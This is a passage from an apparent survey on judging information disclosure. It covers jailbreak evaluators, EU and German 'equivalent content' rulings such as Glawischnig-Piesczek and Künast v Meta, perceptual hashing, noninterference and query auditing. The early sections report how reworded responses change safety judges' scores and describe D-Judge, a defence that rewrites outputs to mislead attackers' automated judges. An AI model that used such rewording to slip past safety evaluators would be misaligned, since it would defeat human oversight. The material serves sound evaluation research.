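The test rarely counts a refusal as an answer, but it misses many real answers. On 204 human-labelled responses, β averaged 0.01 or less for each kind of refusal and 0.06 for incoherent text, while α averaged 0.40 for substantive answers and 0.43 for incomplete ones. With α = 0.40 and β = 0.01, a reconstruction rate of 30% is compatible with a true success rate of between 29% and 50%. The museum's secret would be especially easy to miss, because the reply "Room 5" discloses the location but could answer many other questions.

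Davis and colleagues compared the test with the human ratings from the StrongREJECT study, using the same three small models as before. Its average error was 0.136 to 0.154, lower than when those models used the StrongREJECT instructions (0.240 to 0.389) or simply judged whether the response complied (0.165 to 0.191). This is good evidence that the method helps small models judge responses, but it doesn't show that the method is better in general, since Souly and colleagues had reached 0.077 on the same responses with GPT-4o-mini. On another labelled collection, from the HarmBench benchmark, the reconstruction test had an F1 score of 54% to 79%, depending on the model, compared with 74% for the old refusal-phrase test.

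Reconstruction also made results depend less on the judge. For one jailbreak method, the reported success rate ranged from 6% to 88% across the three judge models when they judged responses directly. With reconstruction, it ranged from 36% to 48%. Each judge model also influenced which responses the experiment produced, so some of the remaining spread may reflect real differences between the responses.

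The proof assumes a perfect way to tell whether two requests ask for the same information, so the test needs a definition of sameness from elsewhere. In practice, a model judges sameness by following written instructions to compare the requested actions and outcomes. If the clerk lists the seven rooms without the painting, the model may reconstruct the question as "Which rooms do not hold the painting?" The result then depends on whether the model recognises that this asks for the same information as the forbidden question.

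### Equivalent responses with different scores

A score that measures content should be the same for two responses with the same content. Gong, Wei and colleagues (2026) show in *D-Judge* that judge models often fail to meet this requirement. They were developing a defence that rewrites a model's responses to mislead the automated judges that some attackers rely on, so they needed many responses that differed in apparent harmfulness but not in meaning.

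They began with moderately harmful responses from a public dataset. For each one, a model wrote five versions meant to seem more harmful and five meant to seem less so. A safety classifier, Llama Guard, estimated the probability that each version was unsafe, and another model used two-way entailment to check that the meaning had not changed. The training set has 17,988 samples. Among their rewrites, 61,379 more harmful-looking versions and 53,826 less harmful-looking ones passed the entailment check and moved Llama Guard's estimate in the intended direction.

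In one example, a judge gave 3 out of 5 to a response that described how people infringe copyright. A version phrased as commands scored 4, and one full of words like "might" and "could" scored 2, although both passed the check. Gong and colleagues then trained a model to rewrite responses to seem more harmful, and tested it on 14 judge configurations. Depending on the configuration, 45% to 70% of the rewrites passed the check and either raised the judge's score or changed its verdict from safe to unsafe. With the StrongREJECT instructions, 56% did.

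The entailment check makes mistakes too, so people examined 100 rewrites from the dataset and judged whether each gave the same amount of actionable information as the original. They agreed with 90% of the check's approvals but only 73% of its decisions overall. These figures imply that people considered 75 of the 100 rewrites equivalent, so approving every rewrite would have matched their judgments slightly more often (75%), but with 25 wrong approvals instead of about 6. If the check was about as reliable on the trained model's rewrites, wrong approvals are too rare to explain most of the score changes.

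Some of the difference in scores may be legitimate. A command endorses an action that a description only reports, and an entailment test can miss this because commands are neither true nor false. StrongREJECT also scores how convincing a response is, which depends partly on its wording. But a judge that reacts to endorsement or wording is a poor measure of disclosure. If one model writes brisk instructions and another hedges every sentence, the first may look less safe even when both reveal the same facts. The reconstruction test should be less sensitive to tone because its first stage discards the original wording, but Gong and colleagues did not test it.

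### Wrong, partial and indirect answers

Suppose the clerk says "Room 3" when the painting is in room 5. A refusal-phrase test would count this as a success. StrongREJECT probably would too, and so would the reconstruction test if the clerk mentioned the painting, because neither checks whether the answer is true. A validity test should count it as a failure. The visitor has not learned where the painting is, but the clerk was willing to answer and may have better information tomorrow. Wu and colleagues accept that on some subjects a model should refuse regardless of what it knows, and that any answer on those subjects, even a wrong one, should count as a failure of the safeguard.

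Testing for truth is also less reliable when the information is secret. SEAV instructs the judge to lean towards treating a claim as false if a web search finds no support for it. The painting's location tonight is not on the web, so SEAV could reject the correct answer, "Room 5", for lack of evidence. To avoid this, the museum would have to give the evaluator its records.

Researchers disagree about whether a partly useful answer, such as "It is upstairs", counts as a successful jailbreak. Mu groups partial successes with full ones. Huang and colleagues label incomplete answers as failures because they hold that a successful jailbreak makes a model answer a forbidden question as fully as a permitted one. Their evaluator matched 97.27% of the human labels on 330 responses that were not refusals. But the human labellers marked only 73 of those responses as successes, so an evaluator that labelled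 every response a failure would have matched 78%.

Researchers who use a numerical score must still decide what score counts as a success. Wu and colleagues counted StrongREJECT scores above 0.25 as successes, while Davis and colleagues required more than 0.5, so a response that scored 0.4 would succeed in one study and fail in the other. Reporting the scores themselves would be more informative, though Wu and colleagues note that judging one response at a time still misses information spread over several.

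Answers are hardest to classify when they supply the information while answering a different question. When the clerk says that room 5 is at 45% humidity, the reconstructed request is about humidity, so the test does not count the answer as a success, even if the visitor knows that this humidity reading identifies the painting's room. The other evaluators also compare the original request with the response, without a record of what the visitor knows.

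The comparison instructions written by Davis and colleagues have a similar effect. They treat causing something and preventing it as different requests, even on the same topic. This suits a rule about what a response helps someone do, but not a rule about what information it gives. If a security guard asks which room needs extra protection tonight because of the painting, the answer gives the room number, just as an answer to the direct question would. To catch both cases, the museum's judge would have to assess what a visitor with specified background knowledge could work out from the reply.

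## Equivalent content in platform moderation and European law

Researchers who evaluate jailbreaks can have a judge read every response, but a social network receives too many posts for that. Its moderators decide once that an item breaks a rule or a law, and a program then looks for copies. Programs usually use a numerical threshold for how much a copy may differ from the original and still count. European courts instead use a set of conditions, which since 2019 have formed one of the most detailed legal definitions of equivalent content.

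### Fingerprints for pictures

The simplest matching program computes a short string of digits, called a cryptographic hash, from each file. Identical files have the same hash, and different files practically never do. Changing one pixel or saving a picture again at lower quality produces a completely different hash, so this method finds only exact copies.

A perceptual hash changes little when the picture changes little. A basic version shrinks the picture to a grid of 8 × 8 grey squares and works out their average brightness. It then writes 1 for each square that is brighter than the average and 0 for each of the others, which gives 64 digits. To compare two pictures x and y, the program counts the positions at which their digits differ:

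d(x, y) = the number of positions i where xᵢ ≠ yᵢ

The pictures match if d is at most a chosen threshold. With a threshold of 10, a resized copy that differs in three positions matches. Two unrelated pictures would differ in about 32 positions if their digits were like coin tosses, so they normally don't match. Meta's PDQ, a hash released in 2019 for anyone to use, has 256 digits and a suggested threshold of 31.

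A higher threshold finds more altered copies but also produces more false matches. As with text similarity scores, two pictures that each match a third may not match each other. If each differs from the third in 20 positions, they can differ from each other in 40.

Under the coin-toss assumption, PDQ would match two unrelated pictures about once in 10³⁷ comparisons. Real pictures often share a layout, so false matches are far more common. Apple reported in 2021 that NeuralHash, the perceptual hash in its plan to detect images of child abuse, had wrongly matched 3 of 100 million harmless photographs. At that rate, a platform that received a billion pictures a day would have about 30 false matches daily. Apple intended to review an account only after about 30 matches, and it later dropped the plan. The reported rate does not count altered copies that the hash misses.

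Mistakes in the list of forbidden pictures can matter much more. In 2022 Meta's Oversight Board, an independent body that reviews the company's moderation decisions, described the case of a cartoon about police violence in Colombia that a moderator had wrongly added to the list. Meta's matching program then correctly identified and removed hundreds of copies that users posted. Of the 215 users who appealed, 98% won, yet the cartoon stayed on the list until the Board took up the case.

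Even when perceptual hashing matches pictures correctly, it compares how they look, which can differ from what they disclose. Suppose an employee leaks a photograph of the museum's painting next to the sign for room 5, and the museum asks a platform to remove every copy. A perceptual hash will find smaller and recompressed copies. It will probably also match a copy with the sign blurred, which no longer discloses the room. But it will probably miss a visitor's photograph of the same wall from another angle, which discloses as much as the leaked one.

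### Quoting and reporting

A hash also doesn't record why someone posted an item. A newspaper may print a frame from a propaganda video in an article about the propaganda, and someone who receives a threat may publish it to show what happened. Both copies have the same hash as one posted by a supporter.

The law has long distinguished reporting a statement from promoting it. In Jersild v Denmark (1994), the European Court of Human Rights held that Denmark had violated a television journalist's freedom of expression by convicting him of helping to spread racist remarks. A group of young people had made the remarks in an interview that he broadcast. The court ruled in his favour because his programme reported the remarks and did not promote them.

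The European Union's 2019 copyright directive makes a similar distinction. Large sharing platforms must try to keep out works that rights holders have identified, but users may still quote, criticise, review and parody them. Poland challenged the directive, and the EU's Court of Justice upheld it in 2022, but said that a filter that could not adequately distinguish lawful from unlawful uploads would be incompatible with freedom of expression.

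YouTube's figures give a rough idea of how often matching goes wrong. In the first half of 2021, the company recorded about 722 million claims from Content ID, which compares uploads with a library of copyrighted works. Uploaders disputed about 0.5% of the claims and won about 60% of those disputes, or 2.2 million. The number of unjustified claims could be higher, since many people don't dispute them. The figures also combine two kinds of error, because an uploader can win if the program matched the wrong work or if it matched the right work but the uploader was entitled to quote it.

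People miss the context too. In 2021 Facebook removed an Egyptian user's post that shared an Al Jazeera news item about a threat from the armed wing of Hamas. Facebook's policy on dangerous organisations allowed news reporting, and the company restored the post after the Oversight Board selected the case.

### What the EU Court of Justice means by "equivalent"

In April 2016 a Facebook user shared an article about the Austrian Greens, illustrated with a photograph of Eva Glawischnig-Piesczek, then the party's chair, and added a comment calling her, among other things, a "corrupt oaf". Facebook did not delete the comment when she asked. In December 2016 the Commercial Court in Vienna ordered the company to stop publishing photographs of her alongside the comment's assertions or words of equivalent meaning.

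An appeal court upheld the order for identical assertions, but required Facebook to act on equivalent ones only if somebody had brought them to its attention. The Austrian Supreme Court then asked the Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU) whether EU law allowed a broader order. Such an order risked conflicting with the EU's E-Commerce Directive, which barred any general obligation for hosts (companies that store users' posts) to monitor what they store. That rule is now in the Digital Services Act.

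In *Eva Glawischnig-Piesczek v Facebook Ireland Limited* (2019), the CJEU allowed courts to order the removal of content identical to what they have found unlawful, whoever posted it. They may also order the removal of equivalent content, on three conditions:

1. The post conveys a message that remains essentially unchanged from the unlawful one.
2. It contains the elements that the court order specifies.
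3. The differences in wording do not require the host to make an independent assessment of the content.

The CJEU requires an equivalent post to carry an unchanged message because it considers a statement defamatory for the message it conveys, whatever the wording. If an order covered only the exact words, other users could repeat the insult with trivial changes, and the victim would have to sue each time. But the court also describes equivalent posts as "worded slightly differently" and as diverging "very little" from the original. Two sentences can entail each other and differ much more in wording, so the legal definition is narrower than two-way entailment.

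The German text of the ruling makes the contrast clearer than the English. It uses *wortgleich* (the same in words) for "identical" and *sinngleich* (the same in sense) for "equivalent". The German text appears in the Austrian Supreme Court's record of its questions, OGH (2017).

The host looks for the specified elements. The CJEU's examples are the name of the person concerned, the circumstances in which the court found the infringement, and "equivalent content to that which was declared to be illegal". The last example is circular because equivalent content is the term being defined. The Vienna order was more helpful because it specified a photograph of one woman and three particular assertions.

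The CJEU's legal adviser in the case, Advocate General Maciej Szpunar, proposed limiting orders about equivalent content to posts by the original user. The judges did not adopt this limit, but they used the phrase "irrespective of who requested the storage" only for identical content. However, they stressed that other users might repost unlawful material, which suggests that an order may also cover other people's equivalent posts.

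### Sameness without judgement

The ban on requiring an independent assessment limits the definition most. The other two conditions concern what a post says and contains, while this one concerns how hard it is to recognise the post as equivalent. If a reader is described by background knowledge K and available effort t, the host's K is the court order and its t is close to zero. Two posts can convey exactly the same message and still fall outside the definition if someone would have to think to see that they match.

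Suppose a court had banned the statement "The painting is in room 5". The order could also cover "The painting hangs in room 5". "The painting is in none of rooms 1, 2, 3, 4, 6, 7 and 8" conveys the same message to anyone with a floor plan, but a host would need the plan and a little reasoning to recognize this, so the order would have to list that version separately. A post saying that room 5 is at 45% humidity would be even further outside the definition.

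The word "independent" can be read in two ways. It may mean that a host need not decide for itself whether a new post is unlawful, because a court has already ruled on the original message, though a moderator may still have to compare the two. Or it may mean that the host need not judge meaning at all. The wording favours the second, stricter reading, because the CJEU refers to an assessment "of that content", not of its legality. The court also says that hosts can avoid such an assessment because they have "automated search tools and technologies".

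That explanation ties the definition to the state of technology. In 2019 search tools were good at finding strings of words and known pictures. A language model can now compare the meaning of two posts, though it makes errors that tests of paraphrase have revealed. The judgment does not settle whether a host's use of such a model counts as a search or an assessment. If it counts as a search, the range of equivalent content grows as models improve, but if it counts as an assessment, better models do not change what a court may order.

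### The Austrian test

Austria's Supreme Court (Oberster Gerichtshof, OGH) first turned the conditions into a working test in March 2020, in a case the broadcaster ORF had brought against Facebook. OGH (2020) defines content as the same in sense if its core corresponds to the content already judged unlawful. A layperson must be able to see the match at first glance, or technical means such as filter software must be able to establish it. The order must also state precisely enough the criteria that made the original content unlawful.

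A first glance is a sensible standard for a condition about effort, since it depends on what an ordinary person sees without investigation. The filter software alternative is less clear because the operator can choose any threshold for a match. The test needs to specify either a threshold or a limit on false matches, but it includes neither.

The Supreme Court ruled on Glawischnig-Piesczek's case in September 2020 and upheld the order. Facebook had argued that a ban on equivalent words would oblige it to monitor everything in advance. According to the court's summary, *Worldwide Obligation of Facebook to Cease and Desist*, the judges replied that the order specified the conduct it required, made clear why the comments were unlawful, and did not require Facebook to make an autonomous examination. This reply is convincing for posts that repeat one of the three assertions beside her photograph,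 but weaker for "words of equivalent meaning", because the order gave no examples of such words.

The two Austrian orders also differ in where they apply. EU law does not prevent worldwide orders, as long as they respect international law. Facebook asked too late for the Glawischnig-Piesczek order to be limited to Austria. IPKat's *Austria's highest civil court applies CJEU Glawischnig-Piesczek ruling* (2020) explains that ORF, the broadcaster in the other case, had not asked for a worldwide ban, so the judges assumed it wanted one for Austria alone.

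### Objections and replies

Article 19, an organisation that campaigns for freedom of expression, objected in 2019 that the CJEU had overlooked the limits of automated filters. It argued that platforms would remove posts regardless of context, and that a court in one country could order the removal of posts that are lawful elsewhere. Daphne Keller, a lawyer at Stanford University, had warned shortly before the judgment that filters cannot distinguish an unlawful post from the same material in a news report or a parody. The law firm RPC wrote in *Obligations to remove content* that finding equivalent content may take human judgement as well as search tools.

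The CJEU's conditions answer RPC's point fairly well, because on the strict reading no order can cover a variant that takes human judgement to find. They also partly answer the complaint about general monitoring. A filter has to scan every post to find the forbidden ones, so in one sense it monitors everything. But the judges' distinction depends on what a host must look for, and searching all posts for one named person and one insult is a much smaller duty than searching them for anything unlawful.

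The objection about context is harder to answer. The ban on requiring an independent assessment protects the host from difficult work, but not a user whose lawful post resembles the unlawful one, because a host that wants to avoid trouble can remove every match. Verbatim quotations are most at risk because the CJEU attaches the condition about assessment only to equivalent content. By the judges' own reasoning, a newspaper that reports an insult conveys a different message from the person who made it, but the words are identical and the judgment contains no exception for quoting them. A court can add an exception to its order, although a filter may be unable to apply it.

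### Künast v Meta

A German case has tested how far the host's duty extends when there are hundreds of variants or more and recognising them takes some judgement. It began with a television discussion in 2010, in which the author Thilo Sarrazin got the surname of another guest, Aygül Özkan, wrong (Nicolaus, 2026, *Künast-Klage gegen Meta*). The Green politician Renate Künast told him that integration starts with "you, as a German", remembering Özkan's name. Someone later changed the ending to make Künast say that integration starts with "you as a German learning Turkish".

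By 2015 Facebook users were sharing the false quotation as a meme, with Künast's picture. She published a correction that year, but the meme kept returning in new versions and at new web addresses, sometimes with abuse added. Meta, Facebook's parent company, deleted the copies she reported and left the others online. In April 2021 Künast sued to make Meta find and delete every copy.

The Regional Court in Frankfurt ruled for Künast in April 2022 and awarded her €10,000 in compensation. It held that Meta had to find every variant with the same core, even if Künast did not supply the address of each one. The Higher Regional Court in Frankfurt largely upheld this in January 2024 but cancelled the compensation. According to HateAid (2024), which supports victims of online abuse and backed the lawsuit, the judges reasoned that only the platform could find such posts effectively and remove them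 promptly.

In *Facebook's obligation to review content of similar meaning*, the law firm Heuking (2024) explains that the appeal court treated a meme as the same in sense if it gives the false impression that the quotation comes from Künast. The meme can differ by more than spelling, for instance because someone has added words or graphics. The judges expected Meta to search automatically, but held that a "human, case-by-case assessment" could also be reasonable where necessary.

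Heuking considers this compatible with the CJEU's ruling. The firm argues that the CJEU expects hosts to use automated tools to search for posts, but not to judge what they mean. Since such tools miss irony and sarcasm, a ban on human checks would leave some equivalent posts undiscovered. The argument depends on the looser reading of "independent assessment". On the strict reading, posts that need a human check are not equivalent, so no order could require Meta to find them.

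Meta appealed to the Federal Court of Justice, Germany's highest civil court, which heard the case on 18 February 2025. In its announcement of the hearing, *Letzte Instanz BGH* (2025), HateAid said the case could finally settle what platforms must do to delete illegal content. Instead, the judges stayed the case to wait for a CJEU ruling on Russmedia, an online marketplace operator.

In the meantime, the Frankfurt appeal court applied its approach to deepfakes (AI-made videos) of the doctor and television presenter Eckart von Hirschhausen. According to his lawyers, SKW Schwarz, a provider that knows of one infringement must actively look for others with the same meaning. The court's definition covers posts with identical text and image, and posts that differ in features such as resolution, cropping or colour filters. Perceptual hashes handle such differences well, so finding these posts takes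 much less judgement than recognising a reworded meme.

The CJEU decided Russmedia on 2 December 2025. *EuGH-Urteil in der Rechtssache Russmedia* (2025), a joint press release by the data protection commissioners of Berlin and Hamburg, explains that hosts can share responsibility under data protection law for unlawful posts by their users. That gave Künast a possible second way to get the same result, because a false quotation beside someone's name and picture is also personal data.

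The Karlsruhe judges resumed the Künast case and, on 27 October 2026, referred questions on six points to the CJEU. According to Unternehmen-Heute's *Rechtsstreit zwischen Künast und Facebook*, a report by the news agency AFP, they want to know:

- whether the operator of a network like Facebook, which does not edit posts before they appear, bears full responsibility under data protection law;
- whether such an operator benefits from the E-Commerce Directive's limits on liability;
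- what criteria make such a network a hosting service;
- whether it must check similar posts for unlawfulness only automatically, or also independently and by hand.

The question about manual checks concerns the ambiguity in "independent assessment". Meta says it cannot make the comparison by automated means alone and would need moderators. According to Nicolaus, Künast told the Karlsruhe court that a private person cannot hire 30 people to search the world for equivalent posts. Both claims can be true, in which case the CJEU has to decide who bears the burden of identifying equivalent posts. It could leave more variants online or make Meta pay people to find them. The German proceedings are on hold until it answers.

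### One word, another language and an ironic quotation

Suppose a court order names Künast, her picture and the false quotation, and requires the removal of equivalent posts. If a user changes one word of a post's caption, from "learning Turkish" to "speaking Turkish", the order still covers the post because the message is essentially unchanged, the specified elements are present, and anybody can see the match at a glance.

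Replacing "Turkish" with "Arabic" also changes only one word, but it alters what Künast supposedly said. The Frankfurt appeal court's criterion would probably cover the new version, because it still gives the false impression that she made such a remark. The result is less certain under the CJEU's test, because a host has to decide whether the language is part of the essence of the message.

Her genuine remark is harder for software to classify. In German, the false quotation has eleven words, and the real one begins with the same eight. A filter that looks for shared wording could therefore match a post that corrects the false quotation, even though the real remark was about remembering a colleague's name.

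Translating the meme into English changes nearly all the words but not the message. The CJEU refers to slight differences in wording, which suggests that the judges were not thinking of translations, but their reason for covering variants applies equally to them. Whether recognising the translation requires an assessment depends on the host. A moderator who reads no English cannot match it at first glance, but translation software can make the comparison in seconds, which may satisfy the alternative in the Austrian test. The court issuing the order can avoid this doubt by including translations in it.

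A user might post the unaltered meme ironically, with the comment "And I am the Emperor of China." The picture, name and wording all match, but the user is telling readers that the quotation is false. The message has changed, so the post is not equivalent, and under the Frankfurt criterion it gives no false impression to readers who understand the joke. But the host has to interpret the comment to recognize this, and the CJEU said an order must not require that kind of work. A program that compares only the picture and the caption will find a perfect match and remove the post. It would also remove a fact-checker's article that reproduces the meme under the heading "False".

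## Inference from related facts in information-flow security

Engineers who study information flow, or how a system's secrets affect what outsiders see, ask what an observer could learn about a secret from everything the system shows. They do not compare texts, as a content moderator does when checking each new post against one that a court has already banned. A reply's wording and topic make no difference to them, so they treat an answer about humidity the same way as an answer about a painting.

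### Replies that stay the same

Joseph Goguen and José Meseguer published the central definition, noninterference, in 1982. SRI, the research institute whose computer scientists developed the theory, says that one part of a system does not interfere with another if none of the first part's actions can influence what the second sees afterwards.

In the usual version, some inputs are secret and the others are public. Write out(q, s) for everything an observer sees when the public inputs are q and the secret is s. A system that always gives the same output for the same inputs has noninterference if, for every q and every pair of secrets s₁ and s₂,

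out(q, s₁) = out(q, s₂)

At the museum, q is the series of requests that a visitor makes, and s is the number of the painting's room. The desk's replies must be identical whichever of the eight rooms holds the painting. If moving the painting could change the truthful answer to a request, the desk may not give that answer. The answer to the direct question changes, in any language, and so does the list of the seven empty rooms. The answers about floor, wing and side each change for some moves, and the answer about room 5 changes when the painting enters or leaves that room. The humidity reading also depends on where the painting is, because the museum sets the humidity for the painting. The desk may therefore answer none of the six requests. It may still give the closing time, or say "I can't help with that", as long as it would say the same wherever the painting was.

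Under this rule, the clerk does not have to choose which of the three questions about floor, wing and side to refuse, because each fails the test by itself. The clerk also does not have to find out who knows about the humidity, because the rule treats every visitor alike. But the heating engineer gets no reading, and a visitor who only wants to know whether to take the lift gets no help.

The result also depends on what the observer can see. *A Semantic Hierarchy for Erasure Policies* (Del Tedesco, Hunt and Sands, 2011) describes a system that scrambles a secret with a random key and then overwrites the key. Someone who sees only the scrambled version learns nothing about the secret, but someone who also saw the key can recover it. The museum could do the same by drawing a number from 1 to 8, adding it to the room number (counting on from room 1 after room 8) and posting the result at the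 desk. A visitor who missed the draw would learn nothing from the notice. Observers can also learn from delays. If the clerk always says "I can't tell you" but hesitates when the painting is upstairs, the reply fails the test because the delay gives away the location, even though the words alone would pass.

A reply can satisfy noninterference and still help someone find the painting. If the harpsichord always stands in room 5, the desk's answer about it is the same wherever the painting is. Noninterference therefore permits that answer, even to a visitor who has heard that the painting is hanging beside the harpsichord.

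### Naming the permitted distinctions

Few useful systems meet such a strict condition. A login screen has to treat a correct password differently from a wrong one, so every rejected guess reveals something about the password. A hospital that publishes the average age of its patients reveals something about their confidential records. Security policies therefore allow declassification, the deliberate release of part of a secret.

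Del Tedesco and colleagues write such a policy as an equivalence relation R on the possible secrets. Any two secrets that R groups together must look the same to the observer:

if s₁ R s₂, then out(q, s₁) = out(q, s₂)

In their example, a ticket machine charges a customer's credit card and keeps only the last four digits of the card number to deal with later enquiries. R relates two card numbers when their last four digits match. If the machine's records would differ for two related numbers, it has kept too much. A relation that groups all the numbers together requires the machine to keep nothing about the number, which is noninterference again, and a relation that puts each number in its own group allows it to keep the whole number. These relations are the partitions from the lattice of information, used here to limit what a system may reveal.

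Suppose the museum decides that visitors may know the floor. R then relates two rooms when they are on the same floor, and the clerk may answer "upstairs". The clerk still may not answer "Is it in room 5?", because rooms 5 and 6 are both upstairs and would get different answers. In general, the clerk may answer a question exactly when knowing the floor is always enough to answer it, which logicians describe as the floor question entailing the other question. This reverses a safety rule, because the director lists what visitors may learn and the clerk refuses to reveal anything more. The director has to consider all the permissions together. If separate memos allow visitors to know the floor, the wing and the side, the combined policy allows them to know the room.

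Some policies have conditions. In one version of the ticket machine, customers choose whether it keeps their four digits. In another, the machine never keeps digits from StealthCard, an invented brand, and doesn't offer those customers the choice. How much the machine keeps then depends on the card number itself, so anyone who sees it skip the question learns the brand. Del Tedesco and colleagues want policies to state explicitly any part of the secret that a system may retain, so this policy would have to mention the brand.

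Del Tedesco and colleagues define a knowledge set as all the secrets that could have produced what an observer sees. When replies are random, these sets can overlap, and then they do not form a partition. For example, if a clerk always names one empty room, chosen at random, "It isn't in room 3" leaves seven rooms and "It isn't in room 4" leaves a different seven, with six rooms in both. Whether this clerk keeps the secret depends on what the museum wants to protect. No reply confirms that the painting is in a particular room, but every reply settles one yes-or-no question, such as whether it is in room 3. Del Tedesco and colleagues define secrecy for facts and secrecy for queries separately, and the museum would have to choose between them.

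Del Tedesco and colleagues' definitions cover which replies are possible but ignore how probable they are, which is a serious weakness for chatbots. Suppose a clerk names the painting's correct room 99% of the time and otherwise picks any of the eight rooms at random. Every reply is possible for every location, so each knowledge set contains all eight rooms and the clerk passes even the strictest policy. Yet a visitor who goes to the named room will nearly always find the painting. A definition for chatbots has to require each reply to be equally, or nearly equally, probable for all the secrets that the policy groups together. Del Tedesco and colleagues also assume an observer who only watches. They leave to later work observers who, like a visitor at a desk, choose each question after hearing the last answer.

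### Why one transcript is not enough

The museum can read transcripts of past conversations to check whether its clerk followed a rule such as "Never say 'room 5'", because each transcript shows whether the clerk said it. Transcripts aren't enough to check noninterference, which also depends on what the clerk would have said if the painting had been elsewhere. "I can't tell you" might come from a clerk who always says so, or from one who says so only when the painting is in room 5. Even "It's in room 5" doesn't prove a leak, since a clerk who says that every night, wherever the painting is, reveals nothing.

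Michael Clarkson and Fred Schneider named conditions of this kind hyperproperties. In their terms, a trace is the record of one run of a system, and an ordinary property is a set of permitted traces. A hyperproperty is a set of permitted systems, each represented by all the traces it can produce, so whether a system qualifies can depend on how its traces compare. Two traces can show that a clerk with fixed replies breaks noninterference if the requests are the same but the painting is in different rooms and the replies differ. Showing that the clerk obeys noninterference requires eight traces, one for each room, for every series of requests a visitor might make.

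*Mathematical Models of Computer Security* makes the point more generally: security properties "cannot be captured by simply outlawing certain behaviours". They also tend to be lost when programmers start from a loose specification and fill in the details step by step. Suppose the specification lets the clerk refuse with either "I can't say" or "Please ask later". If the programmers replace this free choice with a fixed rule that the clerk says "I can't say" when the painting is upstairs and "Please ask later" when it is downstairs, the refusal reveals which floor it is on, even though the clerk still uses only permitted replies.

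This limits what jailbreak evaluation can establish about secrets. An evaluator that reads one response at a time can recognise the forbidden answer in it, but can't tell whether a refusal would have changed if the secret had been different. A tester who controls the secret can find out by changing it and repeating the conversation.

### When a refusal gives the answer

Hospitals and statistical offices had to deal with inference long before chatbots. They want to answer questions about groups while keeping individual records secret, but a few answers about groups can reveal an individual record. For example, if the larger of Ann's and Ben's bonuses is 9 and the larger of Ann's and Cara's is 4, then Ann's is at most 4, so Ben's must be 9. This example is adapted from Vitaly Shmatikov's university lecture *Query Auditing*.

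A query auditor is a program that looks for such disclosures. An offline auditor examines a finished series of queries and answers, and can only detect a breach. An online auditor checks each new query against the earlier answers before the database replies, so it can prevent a breach.

The auditor has to take account of what people know about the data in general. Shmatikov gives these three totals:

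x + y + w = 1

y + z = 1

x + z = 1

The totals have many solutions if the four values can be any numbers, but only one if each value is 0 or 1, showing for instance whether an employee is off sick. The second and third totals imply that x and y are equal. Both must be 0 because the first total is 1, so w and z must both be 1. An auditor that did not account for the restriction to 0 and 1 would allow all three queries and disclose all four records.

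When each record shows only whether an employee is off sick, even a single total can reveal a record, since a total of 2 for two employees shows that both are off sick. An auditor that refuses every query whose answer might reveal a record would therefore refuse every total. If the auditor instead looks at the true records and refuses only when the true answer would reveal one, its decision to refuse depends on their secret contents.

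A clerk makes the same mistake by refusing to say whether the painting is in room 5 only when the true answer is "yes". The refusal then reveals the same information as a "yes" would. Under noninterference, a refusal is an output like any other, so the desk must either refuse the question whichever of the eight rooms holds the painting, or never refuse it.

Shmatikov repeats two examples from the computer scientist Kobbi Nissim in which the leak is less obvious. In one, the asker learns that three numbers add up to 15 and then asks for the largest, but the auditor refuses to give it. If the largest were more than 5, naming it would not show which of the three it was, so the auditor would have had no reason to refuse. The asker can therefore infer from the refusal that all three numbers are 5.

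In the other example, the numbers lie between 0 and 100, and the auditor must not let anyone learn a number to within 1. It refuses to give the sum of the first two, which reveals that they are both between 0 and 1 or both between 99 and 100. It then gives an answer that looks safe, that the second and third add up to 50. The second number can't be 99 or more, so the first two must be between 0 and 1 and the third between 49 and 50. The asker now knows all three numbers to within 1.

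Krishnaram Kenthapadi, Nina Mishra and Nissim proposed simulatable auditing as a remedy in 2005. The auditor decides whether to refuse by looking at the new query and the earlier queries and answers, but never at the data. The asker can see the same information and predict the decision, so the asker learns nothing new from a refusal. In the example with the sum of 15, the auditor sees that all three numbers could be 5 and refuses to name the largest, whatever the numbers are. A clerk who follows this method refuses to say whether the painting is in room 5 even when it is in room 2. But if someone at the desk has already said that the painting is upstairs, the clerk can truthfully answer "no" to "Is it in room 2?", because the visitor can already work that out from the floor plan.

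A simulatable auditor refuses many queries that the true data would not have required it to refuse. With yes-or-no records and no tolerance for any breach, it refuses every total, so it is useful there only to an office that accepts some risk. *Statistical Database Auditing Without Query Denial Threat* (2014) proposes an alternative auditor that works out what each refusal reveals and takes this into account when judging the next query. In the example with numbers between 0 and 100, this would stop the answer that completes the disclosure. But when a single refusal reveals everything, as with the three 5s, the auditor has to consider the refusal's effect before making it.

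### Background knowledge that nobody can anticipate

An auditor has a record of its own answers, but not of what else the asker knows. In 1977 the statistician Tore Dalenius set a goal that would have made this gap harmless: access to a statistical database should not let anyone learn something about a person that they could not learn without it. In *Differential Privacy*, the computer scientist Cynthia Dwork showed that a useful database cannot in general achieve this. Suppose exact heights are sensitive, and a database gives the average height of women of each nationality. Someone who knows that the radio presenter Terry Gross is two inches shorter than the average Lithuanian woman can use the database to calculate her height, even if she isn't in it. Without the database, that fact would tell them little about her height.

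The general proof relies on a useful release containing something its readers could not have predicted. An informant can use that unpredictable part as the key to a code. Suppose the museum publishes its number of visitors every evening. An informant who knows tonight's figure and the painting's room divides the figure by 8 and tells a thief how much to add to the remainder to get the room number (counting on from room 1 after room 8). If the figure is 412 and the painting is in room 5, the remainder is 4 and the tip is "add 1". The tip alone is useless if all remainders are equally likely, and the attendance figure alone has nothing to do with the painting, but a thief who has both can work out the room.

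Dwork and Naor (2010), in *On the Difficulties of Disclosure Prevention in Statistical Databases*, put a number on the difference that the release makes. With z for the informant's tip, and under conditions that make the release unpredictable enough, they prove that

Pr[success with the release and z] − Pr[success with z alone] ≥ 1 − (γ + μ + δ + 2^−ℓ)

The chance that the data contain no secret of the required length is at most γ, and anyone's chance of finding a secret without the tip is at most μ. δ measures how far the key falls short of perfect randomness, and ℓ is the length of the secret in bits. When all four terms are small, the thief almost always succeeds with the release and almost never without it. In the museum example, the thief's chance of success is 1 with the release and 1/8 without it.

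Publishing a slightly inaccurate attendance figure would not solve the problem. Dwork and Naor show that an informant can construct the key so that any release close enough to the truth produces it. Limiting the thief's computing time, which worked for the riddle about the 600-digit number, doesn't help here because decoding the tip takes very little computation. Encryption avoids the problem by giving the intended reader a key that the eavesdropper lacks. A public database or an information desk can't separate people this way, because anyone entitled to its information may also be the person it must guard against.

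Dwork and Naor call the adversary in their proof "arguably contrived". The informant already knows the secret and could just tell the thief. But even without a conspiracy, a remark about Terry Gross's height can become revealing, or a visitor can hear that the painting hangs beside the harpsichord. The theorem is a convincing argument against promising that replies will be safe whatever the asker knows, though Dwork and Naor do not conclude that people should stop trying to limit disclosure.

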